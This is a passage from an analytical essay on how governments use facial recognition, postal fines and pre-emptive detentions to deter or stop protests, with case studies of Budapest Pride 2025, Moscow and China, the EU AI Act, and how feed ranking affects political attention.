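Fines by post would also be less conspicuous than arrests. When Hungary passed a law of this kind in 2025, critics cited by bne IntelliNews warned that the authorities could penalise protesters remotely, with less need for a visible crackdown. Bystanders who see police dragging people into vans may become angry and join in. A letter reaches one household, perhaps weeks later, and the recipient cannot tell how many others have had one. Punishing people separately also made dependence on the ruling party so effective in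 Venezuela.

In practice, the risk may fall below 5 per cent for a very large crowd. Officials may have to confirm each match, write each notice and answer each appeal, and a government may hesitate to fine a tenth of its capital's residents.

### A model of defiance and self-censorship

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, worked out how much dissent a person will express when an authority is watching. Each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and a boldness, β, which measures how much she cares about acting on her views compared with avoiding punishment. The authority has a tolerance, τ, which is the most dissent it will let pass, as well as a level of surveillance, ν, between 0 and 1, and a severity of punishment, ψ. If someone expresses dissent at level a, the chance that the authority observes it is

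ν + (1 − ν)a.

Stronger dissent is therefore easier to spot, and dissent at level 1 never escapes notice.

Under uniform punishment, everyone whom the authority observes above its tolerance suffers the same penalty. A person who wants to go further than the authority allows then has two sensible choices, which are to express her views in full or to stop at τ. Defiance gains her β(δ − τ) and costs her, on average, ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ]. The gain is larger than the cost if her desired dissent is above

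d = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ).

This holds as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. Otherwise she never defies.

Suppose people with boldness β = 2 face an authority with τ = 0.2 and ψ = 1. If ν = 0.5, the boundary above which they defy the authority is (0.4 + 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the authority sees everything, so that ν = 1, the boundary rises to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Someone with a desired dissent of 0.65 therefore defies the authority in the first case but limits herself to 0.2 in the second, while someone at 0.8 defies it in both. With ν = 0.9 and ψ = 1.6, the boundary is 1.84/1.84 = 1, and nobody with this boldness defies the authority because desired dissent is never higher than 1.

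This last result is due entirely to the harsher penalty, not to the near-total surveillance. With the penalty ψ at 1.6, the boundary is 1 at any level of surveillance ν, because the most extreme dissent is always visible. With ψ at 1, moving from no surveillance to complete surveillance raises the boundary only from 0.4 to 0.7. More surveillance therefore silences the people between those two values, but the authority has to threaten a harsher penalty to silence the most extreme dissenters as well.

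The pattern reverses if punishment is proportional, meaning that it grows with how far someone oversteps the limit. A small infraction is hard to spot and is punished lightly if the authority does spot it, so people with moderate views express them in full. People with stronger views hold back partly. For example, with β = 2, τ = 0.2, ν = 0.5 and ψ = 2, someone who wants to go to 0.5 does so, but someone who wants to go to 0.9 stops at 0.6. Under complete surveillance, people instead either act as they wish, if they are at least as bold as the punishment is severe, or keep within the limit. A flat fine for attending a banned march is close to uniform punishment, whereas fining marchers and imprisoning organisers is closer to proportional punishment.

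Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that governs 100,000 people and learns by trial and error. It starts with a moderate policy. In each round it slightly changes its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and it keeps the change if this does not increase the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run the authority began with little tolerance but was too weak to enforce its limits. Punishing nearly everyone would have been a heavy burden, so it became more permissive until it allowed all dissent. Then it tightened its policy in small steps. People with strong views toned down their dissent a little to stay within the limit, and a little more each time the limit fell, until hardly anyone expressed dissent.

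When the simulated population was much bolder, the authority failed to find a policy that suppressed dissent and went on tolerating almost all of it. Early defiance can restrain an authority by making repression burdensome while the authority is still working out how far to go. This result depends on the model's assumptions that surveillance places no burden on the authority and that each punishment hurts the authority as much as the victim. An automated fine costs the state very little and brings in money, so automation would probably weaken this restraint.

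In the model, the authority can also silence any population completely by tolerating no dissent, observing everything and threatening a penalty severe enough to deter even the boldest person. Since nobody disobeys, the authority never has to carry out the threat. A low number of political prosecutions may therefore mean either that a government is lenient or that its threats work very well.

The model's main limitation for studying protest is that the people in it do not react to one another. A person's risk is the same whether she is alone or among a million others, and she does not become braver when her neighbours protest, so the model has neither safety in numbers nor participation thresholds. This makes it better suited to studying decisions to post a comment than decisions to join a march. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues let people's desires or boldness drift towards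 the average of those around them. This generally made the few bold dissidents more cautious instead of making the cautious majority bolder, and the researchers acknowledged that it could not account for the large cascades of dissent that occur in reality.

### Evidence of chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something they are entitled to do because they fear surveillance or punishment. In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies through a programme called PRISM. In the best-known measurement of a chilling effect, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) compared visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics before and after the news. According to Daymude and colleagues' summary, he found an immediate and statistically significant drop in traffic.

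This is useful evidence because it concerns what people did, and because the laws and penalties had not changed, only people's knowledge that someone might be watching. But reading an encyclopaedia is solitary and easy to give up, and visitors who avoided Wikipedia may have read about the same topics elsewhere. A protest offers company and lets people make a public statement, so someone who no longer looks up a terrorist group might still march.

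Wang and Mayer (2023) observed that after a national security law came into force in Hong Kong in 2020, Twitter users there deleted their accounts or restricted who could see them, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive subjects. However, the law both narrowed what people could safely say and made the penalties much harsher, so the study cannot isolate the effect of being watched. People can also become less restrained. When Gab, a social network, made it clear that it would tolerate hate speech, its users posted it at an increasing rate.

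Other studies rely on what people say about themselves. In a survey that Penney published in 2017, respondents said that a personal legal threat or the certainty of government surveillance would make them censor themselves more than the existence of a relevant law would. If their answers predict their behaviour, a letter addressed to someone personally should deter them more than a new law does, which is a reason to take fines by post seriously. But people may be poor at predicting how they would react to a threat they have never received.

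For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online survey experiments in China in spring 2023, each with more than 1,000 respondents. All respondents read about the benefits of digital surveillance. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, some read that the state uses it to repress dissidents, and some read both. Everyone then rated four measures: cameras in public places, cameras in residential areas, smartphone location tracking and monitoring of smartphone use.

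Respondents generally accepted the cameras but were much less supportive of measures involving smartphones. Learning about the state's aims lowered support for all four measures, especially the more intrusive ones. This is a problem for a government that relies on deterrence, because people have to know that it is watching them for political reasons, and knowing this makes them like the surveillance less. However, the experiments measured approval rather than resistance, despite the paper's title, and people who disapprove of surveillance may still be afraid of it. Most of the people in the survey companies' pools were under 40, and some respondents may have hidden their objections because the questions were about political monitoring in a country that practises it.

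None of this research measured protest attendance. In one case, a government threatened a whole crowd with facial recognition and fines. That case is therefore of particular interest, although it was not an experiment.

### The Budapest Pride march of 2025

Budapest Pride is an annual march for LGBTQ+ rights. In February 2025 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, told its organisers not to bother preparing for that year's event. In March parliament, which his party Fidesz controlled, amended the law on assembly. According to *The Anti-Orbán Pride* (Benedek, 2025), the amendment banned any assembly that breached the Child Protection Act of 2021, a law against exposing minors to supposed LGBTQ+ propaganda. It also made attending such an assembly an offence and allowed the police to identify offenders with facial-recognition software. According to EDRi, a network of European digital-rights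 groups, parliament passed the changes within 24 hours and without public debate, and they took effect on 15 April.

Marchers risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), which RECLAIM's *Hungary's Pride Ban* puts at around 40 per cent of the median Hungarian salary. They could not do community service instead. Organisers faced up to a year in prison. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that the state could collect the fines as taxes, leaving people no effective way to challenge them. It also noted that the amendments extended facial recognition to every kind of petty offence.

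The police refused to permit the march. In mid-June the mayor of Budapest, Gergely Karácsony, announced that the city would hold it as a municipal event, because such events do not need police permission. The police banned it anyway. A few days before the march, temporary cameras went up along the route, and the justice minister threatened the organisers with prison and the participants with fines.

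The march took place on 28 June. International IDEA's *Record participation in Pride march despite crackdown on assembly* (2025) puts attendance at 180,000 to 200,000, and the organisers later claimed more than 350,000. About 35,000 people had come in 2024, so turnout was at least five times as high.

Nobody outside the authorities seems to know whether the police used facial recognition. *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever*, from the Hungarian news site Telex, describes technicians removing the temporary cameras within an hour of the event. When Telex asked the police whether they had used the software, they said only that they were acting within the law and investigating. Silk (2025), in *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants*, wrote that the authorities had used it to identify participants "in advance", but did not explain how they could have done so before the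 march.

On 7 July the police announced that they would not act against people who had marched, so the threatened fines for taking part never came. Their statement, quoted in part in Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025), blamed the organisers and the city for contradictory messages that may have led people to think the event was legal.

The authorities treated the organisers more harshly. The police named Karácsony as a suspect on 24 July, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged him and recommended a fine without a trial. The Independent's *Budapest's liberal mayor charged for organizing banned Pride event* quotes his reply that he was a "proud defendant". Prosecutors also charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a banned Pride march in the southern city of Pécs.

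In April 2026 Orbán lost the general election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party after 16 years in power. In the same month the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the 2021 law was incompatible with EU law. Prosecutors dropped both cases on 4 June. JURIST's *Hungary prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organizing 2025 Pride March* (2026) reports that the prosecutors cited the court's ruling but maintained that the charges had been lawful when they brought them. In October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law. According to Metro Weekly's *Hungary Removes Anti-LGBTQ Provisions From Orbán-Era Law* (2026), Human Rights Watch had warned that the bill left in place other provisions the previous government had used to ban Pride.

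### Why the threat failed

The mayor's intervention gave people reason to think they would not be punished. They could believe the march was legal, or at least claim afterwards that they had, and the police eventually accepted this excuse for everyone. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Freedom prevails* adds that four human rights groups published legal guidance for participants and prepared legal observers to help them. These efforts lowered the expected penalty but did nothing about the cameras.

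The crowd was also too large to punish. Benedek reports an estimate that processing the footage under existing procedures would have taken 500 years. That is about 22 hours for each of the 200,000 marchers, so most of the time must have been for human work rather than matching faces. Fining only some marchers might have counted as discrimination. The crowd's size still protected people in Budapest because the state had automated, at most, the first step of matching faces.

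Most importantly, the ban gave many more people a reason to march. In a March 2025 poll, 56 per cent of Hungarians opposed the ban, whereas in June only 45 per cent supported Pride itself. The march became a way to protest against Orbán, and Benedek calls it the largest anti-government demonstration in recent years. One older woman wore a sign saying that this was her first Pride. She told a reporter that she had come for freedom in general as well as for LGBTQ+ rights, and that at least five other people had told her it was their first time too. With a uniform fine, Daymude and colleagues' model would predict a smaller march of the most committed people. The model treats desire and boldness as fixed, but in Budapest the threat seems to have increased both.

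The next year's march provides a rough check on whether the ban had brought people out in 2025. Spike (2026), in *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*, reports that the police authorised the event and provided security. The crowd was apparently much smaller than in 2025 although the risk had gone, as we would expect if the ban had brought people out. But the temperature reached 38°C that day, and with Orbán out of office there was less to protest about, which could also explain the smaller crowd.

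The government's weakness may also have mattered. Tisza had been 10 to 15 points ahead of Fidesz in the polls for months, with an election due within a year. People have less reason to fear a slow legal process if they expect the government behind it to lose power before the process ends.

People in Budapest took to the streets despite a law permitting facial recognition, backed by a substantial fine, which shows that such a law is not always enough to keep people away. One campaigner had come close to saying it would be, arguing in a press release from AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, that none of the historic protests of recent decades would have taken place under such circumstances.

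But surveillance may still have deterred some people, because a high turnout does not measure how many stayed away. Someone who had not told her family or employer that she was gay had more to fear from being filmed than from a €500 fine, and she may have stayed at home while several others marched for the first time. We also do not know what would have happened if the police had issued even a few thousand fines and then banned another march. Marchers in Hungary had the protection of an opposition mayor, independent lawyers, competitive elections and an outside court whose rulings Hungarian prosecutors had to respect. People in Hong Kong or Russia could not count on the same protection.

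Even in Hungary, the ban continued to affect other events. On 4 July, six days after the march, the police banned an assembly called a "celebration of rights". According to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026), the police argued that a trans speaker and an openly gay organiser were enough evidence that the event would include prohibited content. Hungary's supreme court upheld the ban within a week. Unlike the march, few ordinary assemblies have a mayor to vouch for them or a crowd too large to fine.

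## How facial recognition lets police stop protests early

A protest too large for police to fine everyone starts with the few people who plan it and the first few hundred who arrive. If police find these people before the crowd forms, officers may never have to face a crowd that size. Unlike deterrence, this pre-emption works on people who have already decided to go, and it works at least as well if they don't suspect it is happening.

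Facial recognition helps police find people they are already looking for. It cannot identify which person to remove from the crowd in Granovetter's square, so using it to stop a protest early depends on a list of names and photographs. The easiest people to put on such a list are those who have protested before.

### From a camera image to a police stop

In live facial recognition, a camera films a street or a ticket barrier, and software converts each face into a set of numbers. The software compares these numbers with those for the photographs on a watchlist. If two sets are similar enough, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. Police are not looking for most of the people they scan. *Power and Protest* (Matulionyte and Zalnieriute, 2024) reports that South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings between January and August 2019 and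 identified nine people for arrest.

Whoever runs the system has to choose how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert. A looser setting catches more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers. Suppose a metro carries a million passengers a day, 50 of whom are on the list. If the software recognises 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other passengers, it produces 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. More than two thirds of the alerts are wrong, even though the software is wrong about only 0.01 per cent of passengers. Staff must either check every alert or let officers stop about a hundred strangers a day.

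To find someone before a protest, police also need to know whose face a camera has recorded and where that person usually goes. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* describes a system in the city of Zhengzhou that tried to link faces to phones by how often they appeared at the same place and time. Over four days in April 2019, it detected more than 67,000 phones and about 8,700 different faces, and matched about 3,000 phones with faces, some with little confidence. Those matches covered less than 5 per cent of the phones, though the share would presumably rise over a longer period. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* found Chinese police asking suppliers for software that uses several pictures of one person to map their route.

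The records behind an alert can be wrong even if the software recognises the right face, as apparently happened in two Russian cases. In October 2022, Moscow police detained the activist Yulia Zhivtsova in the metro because the system had flagged her as a military draftee. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022), she said that the system had used a photograph police took after detaining her at an anti-war protest. They released her but charged her over a "no to war" tattoo on her palm. The International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists* describes the case of a reporter, Ivanov, whom police held for several hours without knowing why the system had flagged him. His news outlet, SOTA, discovered that the picture came from its own post about his release from an earlier detention, which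 took place while he was covering a protest.

Other software detects protests rather than identifying protesters. Dahua, a Chinese camera manufacturer, has offered a feature that alerts the police when somebody unfurls a banner. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* notes that a man with a banner on a bridge inspired the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, but it is not known whether the police used the feature against him. The month after those protests, Shanghai's Xuhui district bought a system with 620 cameras for an area that included a street where people had protested. The AI Incident Database, which summarises reporting by The Washington Post, says that such cameras can detect abnormal crowd behaviour and recognise people wearing masks. These claims come from purchasing documents, which show what the police ordered but not how well it worked.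 ChinaFile analysed about 76,000 purchasing notices and judged the coordination of all this equipment "partial at best".

### Detentions in the Moscow metro

The clearest documented case of police using facial recognition to stop people on their way to a protest comes from Moscow. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) reports that in January 2021 police stopped Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro as he travelled to a rally against the government. They told him that a "Face-ID" camera system had identified him and took him to a station for checks, and he never reached the rally.

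Russian police used facial recognition to detain people preventively more often after the invasion of Ukraine. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted at least 141 such detentions in 2022. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a Reuters report, draws on interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in metro stations. All but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them, and at least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera, the metro's video analysis system. The detentions clustered on days when the authorities expected trouble. Reuters lists 43 on 12 June, Russia's national day, and 41 on 22 August, its flag day, together 60 per cent of the year's total. Police detained another nine people on 22 September, the day after President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation for the war.

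These detentions lasted from ten minutes to 18 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Police who only want to keep someone away from a rally do not need a charge, a trial or even a good reason, since holding the person at a station for a few hours is enough. This makes pre-emption much easier than prosecution. Such detentions are also hard to challenge, because the person may already be free by the time a lawyer arrives.

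It is unknown whether the detentions prevented any protests. Forty-three people is a tiny number in a city of about 13 million, so the tactic could have had a large effect only if the list contained people others would have followed. *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that OVD-Info did not know what was on the authorities' lists. By 2022, Russians who criticised the war also risked long prison sentences, which would have kept many people at home even without cameras.

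Russian police have used facial recognition more often after protests than before them. By August 2023, OVD-Info knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used it against dissenters, and the 141 preventive detentions make up slightly less than a quarter of these. In April 2021 the police let a rally in Moscow pass without mass arrests, and many people thought the authorities had given up. A few days later, according to OVD-Info, officers began visiting participants at home, and detentions and trials followed. Reuters reviewed court cases that relied on surveillance and found that officials had sometimes compared passport photographs with images from city cameras. About 90 per cent of the appeals against 153 guilty verdicts failed. Such delayed arrests deter people from joining the next protest.

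A facial recognition system built to find people on one list can also be used to find people on another. *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (The Moscow Times, October 2025) reported a rights group's claim that enlistment offices were marking men who had appealed against conscription as draft dodgers, so that police could detain them when a camera recognised them. One of these men, aged 19, was taken from the metro to a conscription centre where about 20 others were reportedly being held. The technology has also spread beyond Moscow. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, NtechLab, one of the suppliers, said in October 2023 that its system was working in 60 Russian regions, up from five in 2021.

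In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin. Police had used facial recognition to trace him after he carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, and the ruling had little effect on the police.

### Why a government might prefer prevention

Zimbabwe has repressed protests both before and after they began. In March 2011, when the opposition seemed to be planning a march, the authorities sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, soldiers fired on crowds after a disputed election. The United States expressed concern about the first episode and imposed sanctions after the second. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to introduce a model of when governments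 prevent protests and when they react to them.

In the model, an opposition with a grievance can announce a protest publicly, plan it in secret or do nothing. A public announcement costs nothing, but the government always notices it. Secret planning takes effort and is harder to detect. The government collects clues, estimates the probability p that a protest will happen, and decides whether to block it. If blocking costs ρ and an unblocked protest would cost the government L, it blocks whenever

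p > ρ / L.

Suppose closing a central square costs the government 2, because shops lose business, and a protest would cost it 10. The government closes the square if it thinks a protest is more than 20 per cent likely. If stopping forty known activists in the metro costs only 0.5, it will do that instead whenever the probability is above 5 per cent. Cheaper prevention therefore leads the government to act against many gatherings that would never have happened.

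In the model, an opposition that expects the government to block likely protests never announces one publicly. Planning in secret may help it evade the police, but it loses the open call to action that creates common knowledge. The protests that still occur are the ones nobody predicted, so unpredictable protests may be a sign that the government is preventing many others.

Andirin and colleagues used this idea to measure prevention worldwide. Their data came from alerts that a risk-management company sent to business clients between 2010 and 2019, which often warned of protests in advance. They treated a month without any advance warning of a protest as a sign of prevention. In countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, prevention increased when the prices of a country's commodity exports rose, but violence and arrests at protests did not. Sanctions tended to follow violence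 and arrests but not prevention. The model implies that punishing governments only for visible violence will encourage them to act earlier and less visibly.

The data don't measure surveillance technology, but in this model facial recognition would make protests easier to block, as in the example above, and give the government better clues about who is planning them. Companies are also working on clues that don't involve faces. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese surveillance company whose researchers explored using large language models to combine people's locations, social ties and browsing histories. They wanted to predict what people they considered "harmful" would do next, and with whom. If this worked, it would help a government decide whom to look for, which facial recognition alone doesn't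 do. The documents describe this aim but don't show that such predictions are accurate.

### Police AI and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough study of whether facial recognition reduces unrest. The researchers took 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers then compared prefectures, administrative areas usually made up of a city and its surroundings, quarter by quarter.

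When a prefecture had one standard deviation (a common measure of typical fluctuation) more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They had bought only slightly more before the unrest, and the effect faded afterwards. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't prove one.

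It is harder to test whether AI reduces unrest. Police buy AI where there is unrest, so a simple comparison might make the AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as a source of chance variation. When people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in one city and clear skies in another can affect where else people gather, and the weather is unrelated to how much AI the local police own. The researchers used an algorithm to choose, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

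Their main result, leaving out the adjustments for place and time, is roughly

U = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23WA,

where U is unrest, W is how far the weather favours it and A is the amount of AI the police have accumulated, all in standard deviations from the average. With an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raises unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, the same weather raises it by only 0.69, which is a quarter less.

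In average weather, where W is zero, an extra standard deviation of police AI goes with only 0.01 less unrest, so the result does not mean that police AI cut unrest by a quarter. The technology seems to have weakened outbreaks when conditions favoured them, with little sign of an effect at other times. The estimate is also not very precise. In the basic version, it is statistically significant only at the weak 10 per cent level, though it reaches the usual 5 per cent level once the researchers allow for differences in population.

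Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. But where police had bought both AI and cameras, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination halved the effect of favourable weather on unrest, according to Beraja and colleagues, though calculating it from their coefficients gives a reduction of about 60 per cent. This fits the chain described earlier, since recognition software needs good pictures, and pictures are of little use if nobody can search them. In average weather, places with more of both had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because their police had bought the equipment in response to earlier unrest.

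Local governments that buy AI may have less unrest because they are richer or better run. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with AI that should have no effect, bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. This AI did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did past unrest. These tests make the main result more believable, but they can't rule out that governments buying police AI also tightened control in other ways, such as sending more informers or pressuring families.

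A year after buying AI, police departments were also hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. The software had apparently replaced some of the officers who watch the streets and created work for those who check its output.

The data on unrest have weaknesses. GDELT records only what journalists report and contains little information about how many people took part. About three quarters of the events were demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott, rather than protests. If police with better technology are also better at keeping incidents out of the news, recorded unrest could fall while actual unrest stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, that the counts resemble those from Radio Free Asia, and that the results are similar for protests,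 demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for a conference in August 2026, covers far more protests and looks at individual streets. It mapped surveillance cameras in China by applying image-recognition software to 8.2 million street photographs from 577,637 locations. It then linked the map to 136,330 protests and to records of which cities had bought facial recognition. Cities with facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. In the most heavily monitored places, there were fewer protests within about 200 metres of the cameras and perhaps slightly more between 200 and 400 metres away, which may mean that people moved down the road.

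Only an abstract of the paper appears to be public, so readers cannot yet check how the researchers dealt with other differences between cities or with errors in the camera map. Such errors are likely. *Surveilling Surveillance (2021)*, which used a similar method in American cities, found that a camera usually takes up only 30 to 50 of the more than 400,000 pixels in a street image, and relied on people to confirm the software's detections.

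Both Chinese studies find that cameras have little effect on a city's total number of protests unless the police can identify the people they film. The newer study interprets this as evidence for pre-emption, with visible cameras deterring people locally and facial recognition letting the police reach organisers before a protest grows. That is plausible, but neither study observed the police stopping anyone. People across a city might also stay at home because they have heard that the police can recognise faces, which would be deterrence. Pre-emption and deterrence also reinforce each other. For example, an activist whom the police stop on the way to a rally learns that she is on a list and tells her friends, which can deter them too.

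### Exports

Other governments can buy the same technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled data on 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports did not show this pattern.

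Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest. They did not buy more in the years before or after, and established democracies did not buy more during unrest. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. Election quality declined in countries that bought more surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the imports caused this. Governments that want more control may both buy cameras and rig elections. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies with above-median imports during unrest, one became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

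Other governments probably cannot reproduce China's results by buying the equipment alone. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that imported systems will improve an autocracy's surveillance, but that China's is formidable because it combines technology with the Communist Party's organisation. A government without officials in every neighbourhood may have nobody to send when it receives an alert.

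### Police at American protests

American police have mostly used facial recognition to identify people during or after protests. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute describe police using Geofeedia's software to link people to their social media profiles during the unrest in Baltimore that followed Freddie Gray's death in 2015. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, several protesters faced charges because facial recognition had identified them. In Dallas that year, police asked the public to send in videos of illegal activity at protests, so officers had to do less of the filming.

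Officers have since begun using facial recognition closer to the moment of protest. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that US immigration officers could identify a person by pointing a phone at their face, using an app called Mobile Fortify. In January 2026, a woman who had been observing immigration officers in Minnesota said in a court statement that one of them had addressed her by name and told her that he had facial recognition. Three days later, she lost her membership of a government scheme for faster border checks. The timing does not prove a connection, but it would give a person in her position good reason to suspect one. Local police rules can also be easy to get round. In July 2025, the news site THE CITY reported that a New York detective had identified a student protester with the help of a fire marshal, who had access to facial-recognition software that the police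 department's policy restricted.

These cases show that officers can now use facial recognition to identify a person on the spot, without needing a network of fixed cameras. Unlike in the Moscow detentions, the officers did not use it to stop anyone on the way to a protest.

### What European law allows

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in places open to the public. There are three exceptions:

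- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police may use it only if national law allows it, and only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on people's rights. The exceptions would not cover searching a metro for known activists on the morning of a peaceful rally, or looking for people at a banned march such as Budapest Pride. The Act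 also forbids building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

The Act has weaker rules for identifying people later from recorded footage, which it treats as high-risk but does not ban. The police will need approval within 48 hours of starting a search, except when they first identify a suspect from objective evidence of a crime. They will not be allowed to search without a link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties do not apply until December 2027, although data protection law already limits such searches. The Act also exempts systems that governments use solely for national security. A government that treats a protest movement as a security threat might therefore try to avoid the Act's ban by giving the work to an intelligence service instead of the police.

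## Whether personalised entertainment draws people away from politics

Cameras and watchlists matter only for people who might otherwise protest. Someone who spends every evening watching videos may never think of protesting, so the police would have no need to deter or stop them.

Entertainment may take up people's time. It may also make them more content with their lives, which lowers the satisfaction they would get from joining a protest (G in the rule for joining). Or it may replace news, so that they hear less about injustices and other people's plans to protest. These effects need not occur together. A tenant who watches comedy all evening may be as angry about her rent as before, and someone who watches political videos all evening may be well informed but have no time to go to a meeting.

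### How a feed chooses what to show

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows each user. Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, with the newest first. Most large platforms now rank posts instead. Typically, software predicts how the user will respond to each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

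score = a × expected minutes of viewing + b × chance of a like + c × chance of a reply.

The post with the highest score comes first. Real systems predict many more responses, but three are enough for an example with invented numbers. Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and c is 10, and three posts compete for one tenant's attention:

| Post | Minutes | Like | Reply | Score | Score if c is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
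| Comedy clip | 1.5 | 20% | 1% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Angry post about rising rents | 0.5 | 10% | 8% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Notice of a tenants' meeting | 0.2 | 5% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The comedy clip ranks first with the original weights. If the company doubles the weight on replies, perhaps because replies bring users back, the angry post ranks above it. The formula has no term for politics, so the same software can distract people or agitate them, depending on the weights and on what they react to.

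The notice comes last in the feed either way, because people respond to it by going to a meeting, which the software does not count. The tenant may therefore never see it, even if no government has published anything to bury it. If she does see it, she can't tell from her feed which neighbours have also seen it, so it creates less common knowledge than a poster in the stairwell would.

### West German television and contentment

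The best evidence on contentment predates personalised feeds. In the 1980s most East Germans could watch West German television, which carried uncensored news as well as entertainment, and many scholars later credited it with undermining communist rule. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this belief using a formerly classified survey that an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The survey covered 3,564 people, most of them teenagers and young adults. The institute handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups, such as lecture classes, and collected them in a sealed urn, so respondents could see that nobody could trace their answers.

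People who choose to watch foreign television may already differ politically from those who don't, so Kern and Hainmueller based their estimates on where people worked instead of what they chose to watch. They could do this because the terrain and the distance from the transmitters cut off most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, from West German television. In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents there never watched it, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts. In its simplest form, their method divides the difference in average answers between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people who watched.

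A plain comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the government, but the estimates based on location showed that television had increased it. Respondents rated how far they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and agreed with the way the state used its power. Watching raised their answers by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, after adjustment for differences such as age and parents' occupations. Kern and Hainmueller put the increase at 11 to 15 per cent, but dividing the effects by the average answers gives about 7 to 9 per cent.

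West German programmes also showed unemployment and crime, which might have put viewers off the West. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect on their satisfaction with leisure was clearer, at about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller concluded that television mainly offered an escape from shortages, queues and indoctrination, and so made the government easier to tolerate.

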